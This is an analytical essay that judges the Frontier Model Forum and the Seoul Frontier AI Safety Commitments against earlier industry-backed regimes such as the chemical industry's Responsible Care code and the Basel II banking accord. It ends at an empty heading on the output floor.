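# The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, judged by what became of earlier industry-backed regimes

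## The two AI instruments and five questions for judging them

The Frontier Model Forum and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are two voluntary schemes in which companies that build frontier AI promise to manage its severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Other industries have made similar promises, often with governments looking on, and several of their schemes did little to constrain members. These older schemes are a useful guide to where the AI schemes, which are still young, may be weak.

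### A forum and a set of promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four aims: safety research, best practices for developers, sharing knowledge about risks with governments and academics, and support for uses such as early cancer detection. The Forum is a non-profit that its member companies fund and oversee, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby. On the day of the launch, however, the Fortune reporter Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* that the founders had created the first true AI lobby. Both descriptions could be true, because a body that does not lobby legislators can still supply the definitions and tests they later adopt.

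The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, and the list later grew to twenty. The commitments are voluntary, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will measure and limit severe risks. Each also promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk and to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below them.

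Neither instrument is a treaty or a law. The UK government (2024) files the commitments under "Guidance", and the text contains no penalty. The states at Seoul signed separate documents. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists a declaration by ten countries and the European Union, and a ministerial statement by twenty-seven countries and the Union. The signatories of the ministerial statement agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe.

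### Why governments accept such schemes, and why critics worry

Governments had practical reasons to let companies go first. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He chose to build a state testing institute instead, and pointed out that the companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models. An official who needs that access has a reason to keep relations friendly. Speed was another reason. In the Forum's founding statement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju called the work urgent and said the Forum was well placed to act quickly.

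National borders also limit what a British statute can do. It binds companies that do business in Britain, but the Seoul signatories are based as far apart as California, Beijing and Abu Dhabi. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, note that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. They also suggest a less comfortable motive, the fear of losing investment from companies that can easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state.

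Some of these reasons are better than others. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute quickly responded to the appeal to ignorance in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), calling it "overly bleak" and pointing to years of research on how AI works and what harm it does. Sunak conceded the central objection in the same speech when he said that the only people testing the models for safety were the people building them, under pressure to build quickly. He did not want them "marking their own homework". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, counts the Forum as a case of self-regulation, in which the participants set the standards and little enforces them beyond reputation, contracts and peer pressure. It argues that stronger forms of verification need a trusted third party, which pure self-regulation lacks by definition.

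The other worry is delay. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, allowing firms to regulate themselves saves society administrative costs but also causes delays. Experiments suggest one way this could happen. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes run by firms. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If the same holds for AI, the breadth of the Seoul list, which is its main selling point, could also weaken demand for stricter rules. However, the experiments dealt with environmental rules and measured what people wanted, not what parliaments then did.

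The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported at the time.

### What counts as capture

Critics of industry-backed schemes often use the term "regulatory capture". Scholars such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein were writing about the idea in the 1950s, but its most famous statement came from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never occurs in Stigler's article. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Unlike firms, the state can coerce, and firms with enough political power will use that coercion to keep out rivals. One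 of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best-known evidence came from the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He found that the limits followed economic interests. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Those three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only half the load of a truck that served one.

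The trouble lies in what Stigler inferred from patterns like this one. Stigler held that one should deduce the true purpose of a regulation from its effects, so that whoever gains presumably arranged the gain. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. Every regulation moves money around, they argue (following the economist Roger Noll), so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They define capture more narrowly, as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Whoever alleges it must supply three things:

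- an account of what the public interest requires, stated so that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence of motive or benefit does not meet this standard. The standard excludes even an 1892 letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator in the United States. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss answer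 that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. A similar email from an AI executive would likewise prove only that the executive expected capture.

Hardly any case meets this strict definition. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest American case, but concede that even there proof of the industry's role remains elusive. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, since they think false alarms are a much more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture,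 the public would be better off if the whole arrangement were scrapped or replaced.

### Weak by design

A scheme can fail the public without having been captured. Capture requires a shift away from an earlier, better state. If companies write a voluntary code that never had the power to constrain them, there was no such state, and the code is weak by design. Olney's letter already contains this distinction, though people seldom quote it for that. Olney thought the commission useful to the railways because the courts had limited its functions, so it was already weak when he predicted its capture.

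A captured regulator needs insulation from the industry, but a scheme that is weak by design needs powers it never had, which new staff or stricter ethics rules will not provide. If companies use a weak scheme to stop a stronger law, the lawmaking may be captured, even though the scheme itself is only weak. Showing this would require evidence that the stronger law had a real chance of passing and that the companies used the scheme against it. A signatory that loosens its own safety framework is a borderline case, because the change can be measured against the original framework, but that framework was a private promise rather than a regulation.

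### Two directions of capture

Stigler had in mind rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add a second form, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules loosened, left unenforced or repealed. They think most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this second one. In the conclusion to the same book, they write that the old view of incumbents securing barriers to entry has become hard to reconcile with reality, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation.

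People fear both in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that large technology firms often help shape the regulation they call for, and so obtain laws that entrench them and hold back competitors. The experts interviewed about American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly about the opposite result, weak or absent regulation. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up, as a way the industry influences policy. Such interviews record informed suspicion and would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law.

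The direction matters for the choice of remedy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, partly because AI companies could capture it and partly because other groups with something to lose, from universities to lawyers, could also influence it. That warning is fair, but it does not justify relying on a voluntary scheme that cannot bind anyone. As they stand, the Forum and the Seoul commitments can hardly shut out a rival, because neither requires a developer to get permission to build or sell a model. They could do so indirectly if a legislature copied the incumbents' practices into law and smaller developers could not afford to comply. The more immediate danger is the corrosive one, that they take the place of something stronger.

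### Five questions

Five narrow questions are easier to answer from documents than the broad question of whether a scheme is "captured" or "weak". People can argue about that for a long time without looking at how the scheme works.

1. Who sets the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a company must add safeguards or stop? Test: can anyone make it stricter against the company's wishes?
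2. Who reports? Test: does someone other than the company decide what it must disclose, when and to whom?
3. Who checks? Test: does a person whom the company does not control see the underlying evidence, and not just the company's summary of it?
4. What does leaving cost? Test: what would a company lose, beyond some embarrassment, if it left the scheme, ignored it or rewrote its own promise?
5. Which rules did the scheme displace or lead to? Test: was a stronger rule on offer, and what became of it once the scheme existed?

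A scheme that does badly on the first four questions is weak, whatever its history. Calling it captured also requires knowing whether it used to do better and who changed it. The fifth question is the hardest because the answer depends on what would have happened without the scheme. In Britain, for example, the Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but the government had not yet delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. The Seoul commitments were in force throughout this period, but there was also a fear of losing investment, which might have caused the same delay without them.

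The fifth question does not always count against a scheme either. A voluntary code can serve as a first draft of a law, with companies learning what is workable before legislators make it compulsory. A weak scheme displaces a stronger rule when it prevents, delays or replaces that rule. A later law that borrows from the scheme is evidence against displacement.

### The choice of precedents

The nearest comparisons are three older schemes: Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code; Basel II, a banking accord that let large banks measure their own risk; and CORSIA, a scheme to offset carbon emissions from international flights. In all three, the regulated companies held much of the technical knowledge and had a say in the rules, as AI developers do now. Responsible Care is the closest in form to the Forum because a trade association ran it. Public bodies created Basel II and CORSIA,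 so those two show what industry influence can do when officials write the rules.

All three also have a reputation for weakness, and studying only failures cannot show whether successful schemes share their traits. Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about research on capture, which has taught us far more about how regulation fails than about when it succeeds. The comparison should therefore include two industry schemes that have inspectors and are hard to leave. If companies wrote the standards there too, and the schemes still constrained them, then industry authorship alone cannot explain the weakness of the others.

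Five cases can refute a claim that something always happens, and they can show step by step how a scheme lost or kept its force. They cannot show how often industry-backed schemes fail, because all five, including the two stronger ones, were hand-picked. They are also too few to separate causes that occur together. If the weak schemes all lacked outside checks and were all easy to leave, the cases alone would not show which did more damage. A close match between the AI instruments and the weak precedents would be a reason to expect trouble and a guide to where to look for it, but it would not prove that the AI companies have captured anything.

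## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code without penalties

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code for safety, health and the environment, grew out of a problem that Dow Canada found in the early 1980s. People who lived within six kilometres of a Dow plant had specific opinions about the company, but people further away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. Running its own plants well therefore did little for Dow's reputation while other companies kept having accidents (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004).

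The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but members did not have to sign it. Several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would treat the statement as the standard of care after an accident. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the association made the statement a condition of membership, and it later backed it with six codes of practice.

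The American and British associations followed at the end of the decade. The chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of the programme by 2000, and 52 did by 2006, according to Phillips, who ran the American programme and wrote about it in the trade magazine Quality Digest. The versions varied a good deal. Moffet and colleagues note that in many countries a company could belong to the national association without joining Responsible Care, and that many programmes in developing countries had no audits.

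### How the American code worked

Most of the research concerns the United States, where the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) required every member to adopt the code. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, points out that it specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. The section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

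Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that companies at first had no deadline to implement the code, and that only a hired consultant, who added up the results for the whole membership, knew how any single company was doing. The association's board decided only in 1996 to give the names of the laggards to one of its own committees.

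The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled anyone. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of penalties, since it limits how far competitors may punish one another. King and Lenox contrast the code with the nuclear industry's peer inspections, which a government regulator backed.

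Each company therefore set its own threshold, reported on itself and risked little by falling short, so the scheme was weak by design.

### Adverse selection and free riding

Economists expect three problems with such an arrangement. One is adverse selection. If an association cannot keep out poor performers, it attracts the companies that most need protection from criticism, because they benefit from the other members' reputation. Another is free riding. A better reputation benefits the whole industry, but each company pays the full cost of cutting its own pollution, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. A member can do this by adopting the code without making the effort to follow it, which economists call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats all three as challenges to industry codes in general.

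Sympathetic observers thought companies could discipline each other without formal penalties, but doubted that this would reach every firm. Executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings a year where members could compare their practices and learn from the leading firms. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care in Australia, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on imposing the code on a minority of free riders.

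King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 American facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data for 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned about a third of the facilities. American law requires manufacturers above a certain size to report their toxic releases to the government, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on what companies told the association. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity:

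E = Σ w × e

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical released, and w is one divided by the number of pounds spilled that triggers emergency reporting. A pound of arsenic thus counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

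The companies that joined in 1990 polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry, and they tended to work in the dirtier branches. This partly fits adverse selection. But members were also larger and better known (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised), and such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. In later years, dirty companies did not rush to join, and clean ones did not leave to protect their reputations. King and Lenox also concede that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

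After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but with that method the effect can be estimated only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help.

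Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The programme may still have done what its members wanted. King and Lenox argue that the companies shared a reputation and set out to protect it, and an association can improve a reputation without reducing air pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed.

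### A second look at pollution

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the programme. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raise this objection to King and Lenox and also criticise their data. King and Lenox used the yearly changes in output that plants reported, but plants recorded these inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80.

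To correct for this, they used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which can push the company towards joining but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, though nothing else has changed there. Comparing plants in this way should isolate the effect of membership, provided Dow does not take the cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana.

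An early draft of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, reported no reduction in pollution per employee, and several versions of its analysis showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership in Responsible Care increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress.

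The size of that effect is somewhat doubtful because it changed a lot between versions and appears only after statistical adjustment. In the draft's raw averages, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at member plants and by only 2.6% elsewhere between 1990 and 2000. The safer conclusion is that membership did not reduce pollution, which both teams found using different methods.

### Fewer accidents

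After the BP oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether the programme prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using records of 304 accidents at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Each accident had killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

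Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that already had to cut these pollutants could join for the publicity with little extra effort. Equipment for cleaning exhaust air has little to do with preventing explosions or falls, so this share should not affect accidents directly.

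On this basis they estimated that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a fall of 69%. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence on pollution. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so a programme with no effect would produce an estimate this large up to one time in ten. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimates also conflict. For accidents connected with chemical processes or with the subjects of the code, the estimated rate without the programme was 6.70, which is higher than the 4.31 for accidents of every kind, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimated benefit shrank from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66, though even that would save about $180 million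 a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use costs and rewards to explain why the programme would reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance, and much of the work consists of getting senior managers' attention. The code did that by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and workers had their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and since the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a company could spend the money and get nothing back. On this account, the code worked only where it drew companies' attention to something already in their interest. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

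### Did the code hold back regulation?

The industry openly hoped to avoid stricter laws. Moffet and colleagues list forestalling or influencing regulation among the programme's main objectives in Canada, and report that the association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason for the government not to regulate its members. During a revision of Canada's main environmental statute, the association and its members lobbied against stronger government powers to regulate in future. Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) reported that critics used the British programme's tenth anniversary to call for regulation instead.

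These episodes show motive and effort, but they do not show that the code caused a stronger rule to fail. The programme may have delayed regulation in the United States, but it did not stop it. Phillips wrote that, by the American association's own count, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. By then the code required little beyond the law, which was one of the association's reasons for reform.

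### What certification changed

Another reason was that performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little credit and wanted independent oversight. Reviews had been available to members since 1994, but they were optional, industry managers sat on the review team, and the company decided who saw the report. Customers were also dissatisfied. Ford and General Motors had told their main suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and Ford doubted that the chemical industry's own reviews were good enough.

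In 2002 the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory, at headquarters and at plants, and required members to publish performance data. Members argued fiercely. Some feared the programme would become a paperwork exercise, and others said nobody had shown that management systems improved performance. The requirement took effect from 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after Responsible Care introduced third-party certification. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.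 Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected the large improvement that reformers had hoped for.

A likely explanation is that the auditors certified a management system, not a level of pollution. They could confirm that a company had a procedure for setting targets, but the company still chose the targets. King has argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with some outside power to discipline members, such as the threat of government regulation. Certification supplied only the checks. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities still undergo the audits.

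### Schemes that did remove members

Some trade associations have enforced their codes more strictly. The American chemical distributors, who store and deliver manufacturers' products, started their own code in 1991. According to Nash, their association suspended several companies that missed the first reporting deadline, and later expelled nine that refused an on-site audit by an outside firm. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept audits, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to inspect the distributors they used, and one respected audit was less trouble than a separate inspection by every supplier. In Canada, where external verification began in 1994, the manufacturers' association asked one company to leave because it would not carry out the required public outreach. Canadian members cut their emissions (excluding carbon dioxide) by 63% between 1992 and 1999, but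 new laws and government programmes contributed to that, and Moffet and colleagues had no non-members to compare them with.

Researchers were able to discover that the American code was not reducing pollution because they had emissions data, which a separate law required every large facility to report. King and Lenox remark that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Without such records, outsiders have to judge a scheme by its rules. The warning signs are that laggards can join, membership rests only on members' own reports, and nobody ever loses it.

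## Basel II: banks that measured their own risk

Basel II, a 2004 international accord on how banks must protect themselves against losses, differed from Responsible Care in giving public officials the power to inspect a bank's records and reject its methods. But it also let the largest banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and a bank that reported less risk could operate more cheaply. Economists later compared these estimates with actual defaults and found that banks had understated the risk.

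### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If losses exceed $8 million, the bank can no longer repay everyone it owes. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of capital a bank must have by law.

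Banks tend to want to hold less capital than their supervisors want them to. Lall (2012) explains in *From failure to failure* that shareholders' capital costs a bank much more than debt, largely because debt has tax advantages and implicit government guarantees. Holding less capital also raises the return to shareholders. A profit of $1 million is a 12.5% return on $8 million of capital, but a 25% return on $4 million.

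The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors then drawn from a few rich countries, agreed the first international capital standard in 1988. The Committee cannot make law, so its accords bind banks only once national authorities adopt them. The 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Corporate loans were weighted at 100% and government bonds at zero, so a $100 million corporate loan required $8 million of capital however risky the borrower was.

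This gave banks a reason to choose the riskier, better-paying loans within each category and to move other assets off their books. By the late 1990s, Lall writes, capital levels in the banking system were falling again. In 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace the accord and promised that the new one would at least maintain the overall level of capital.

### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

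Basel II kept the 8% minimum and changed the risk weights. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) gave banks two main ways to calculate them. Under the standardised approach, the weight for a corporate loan depended on the borrower's credit rating from an outside agency. It was 20% for the highest-rated companies and normally 100% for companies without a rating.

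Under the basic version of the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimated only the probability of default, the chance that a borrower would fail to pay within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and the share of that debt it would lose, called the loss given default. To use either version, a bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval and had to meet detailed standards for its data and internal controls. It could not change the 8% minimum or the formula that turned its estimates into risk weights, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

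The Committee described the reasoning behind the formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). For a corporate loan, it amounts to this:

K = LGD × (D − PD) × M

K is the capital required per dollar lent, LGD is the loss given default, and PD is the probability of default. D is the share of such loans that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. The formula subtracts PD because banks cover expected losses separately. M adjusts for the length of the loan.

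Take a $100 million loan to a company, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1%, D is about 14% and M about 1.26. The capital required is 0.45 × (0.14 − 0.01) × 1.26, or about 7.4 cents per dollar. If the bank's estimate is 0.5%, D falls to about 9.8%, M rises to about 1.33 and the requirement is about 5.6 cents. These results match the table of illustrative risk weights that the Basel Committee attached to the accord:

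| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan, at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | $2.37 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | $5.57 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | $7.39 million |
| 1.30% | 100.95% | $8.08 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | $11.99 million |

Halving the estimate from 1% to 0.5% thus saves the bank about $1.8 million of capital, or a quarter, on the same loan to the same borrower. (The Committee also expected to multiply all such results by about 1.06, which would not change the proportion.)

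A supervisor would struggle to tell which estimate was right. A bank with 200 loans of this kind would average two defaults a year if the true probability is 1%, and one if it is 0.5%. Chance could easily produce either number in a given year, so the supervisor would need many years of records, including some from recessions.

### Evidence that banks understated risk

In 1995, the Committee was considering whether to let banks use "value-at-risk" models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on the securities it trades. According to Lall, the Committee's own test found that different models produced significantly different capital charges for the same trades, even after it controlled for the apparent causes. The Committee endorsed the models anyway. A few years later, an American bank, Bankers Trust, reported trading losses above its model's estimate on five days in a single quarter,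 though losses should exceed the estimate on only one day in a hundred.

Those models dealt with trading. For ordinary loans, some of the best evidence comes from Germany. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans to study what happened when banks there switched to their own models. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. In an earlier version of the study, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. In the example above, an error of half a point cut the capital requirement by a quarter.

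Models built in good faith can also miss defaults, especially if they rely on data from good years. That alone would not explain why the errors were larger where banks had more to gain.

Banks also lend to different customers, so one bank's lower estimates may reflect safer borrowers. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) avoided this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to the same company. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. Plosser and Santos still found this pattern after controlling for fixed differences between banks, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower. In an earlier version of the paper, Plosser and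 Santos found that banks' estimates of the probability of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

In *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) found that average risk weights at 115 banks in 21 OECD countries fell once supervisors had approved a bank's models. This is weaker evidence, because the accord was supposed to reward banks that had safe loans and could measure them well. But the fall remained after they accounted for each bank's mix of assets, and they argue that better measurement and modelling choices alone cannot explain it. They also found that the fall was especially large among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from it.

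Together, these studies are strong evidence that incentives biased the banks' estimates. They do not show that bankers knowingly entered false numbers, since a bank could get the same result by repeatedly choosing the more convenient of two defensible assumptions. Supervisors could examine the evidence and reject the estimates, a form of verification that Responsible Care never had, but this did not remove the bias.

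A 2013 speech on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, described the history of capital rules as "the emergence of self-regulation" and called for repair. The label fits how banks measured their risk better than it fits the accord as a whole, because officials wrote the formula and approved the models.

### Did the banks capture the Committee?

Lall thinks that large banks shaped the accord, and that they succeeded by lobbying the Basel Committee before others did. The Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby group for large American and European banks, had close personal links with the Committee. A former chairman of the Committee had co-founded the institute, and its managing director was a friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the negotiations. The institute was already pressing for internal models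 in 1997, and it set up a group to advise on the new accord before negotiations began.

Regulators were sceptical at first. In 1998 economists at the Bank of England warned of "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, and the Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, Lall writes, every member of the Committee had accepted the institute's view. Smaller banks objected when the second draft appeared in 2001, but an official of an American association of small banks recalled that the new approach was "already set in stone". Regulators and large banks had by then invested too much in it to abandon it.

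The expected results favoured the large banks. An American impact study predicted that minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5% at banks using the advanced approach. An international study in 2006 predicted that it would fall by up to 26.7% at such banks and rise by 1.7% at banks using the standardised approach. Lall also lists industry successes outside lending. For example, the Committee dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A former Committee member told Lall that the Committee had gone "too far" in reducing capital for trading and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

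Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a different conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but this did not always give them influence, and when it did, they sometimes made the rules stricter. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), Young found that lobbying depended heavily on whether businesses agreed with one another. This may help explain the large banks' success with internal ratings, since the small banks that disagreed with them arrived late.

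Goldbach, who measured the influence of nine groups on the accord, also found that the banks often lost. International banks had 17 proposals accepted and 26 rejected, while the Committee itself had 28 accepted and 17 rejected. The count treats all proposals alike, however, and permission to use internal ratings was probably worth more to a large bank than many smaller concessions. Even that permission was narrower than the institute's request. The institute had asked the Committee to recognise banks' credit risk models, but the accord allowed only the banks' estimates for each loan, which went into the Committee's own formula.

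The Committee's promise to maintain the overall level of capital provides the testable account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires. The impact studies suggest a shift away from that goal, although they were forecasts, and the Committee said it would adjust the formula if capital fell too far. Whether lobbying caused the shift is harder to establish. Regulators had their own reasons to replace the crude weights of 1988, and the timing that Lall documents is suggestive but cannot show what they would have done without the lobbying. Lall makes a good case that large banks shaped the rules on internal ratings and a weaker one that they captured the whole accord.

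Newer evidence points to influence through national regulators. *The political economy of financial regulation* combines the Committee's leaked voting records with an analysis of public speeches. It reports that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's leading bank did. Here too, a bank and its regulator may have had the same reasons to object.

It is also unclear whether internal ratings displaced a stronger rule. The Committee originally planned to rely on outside credit ratings, which had serious problems of their own. According to Lall, some of the worst losses in the later financial crisis came from securities that had such ratings and that Basel II let banks hold with very little capital.

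### The output floor

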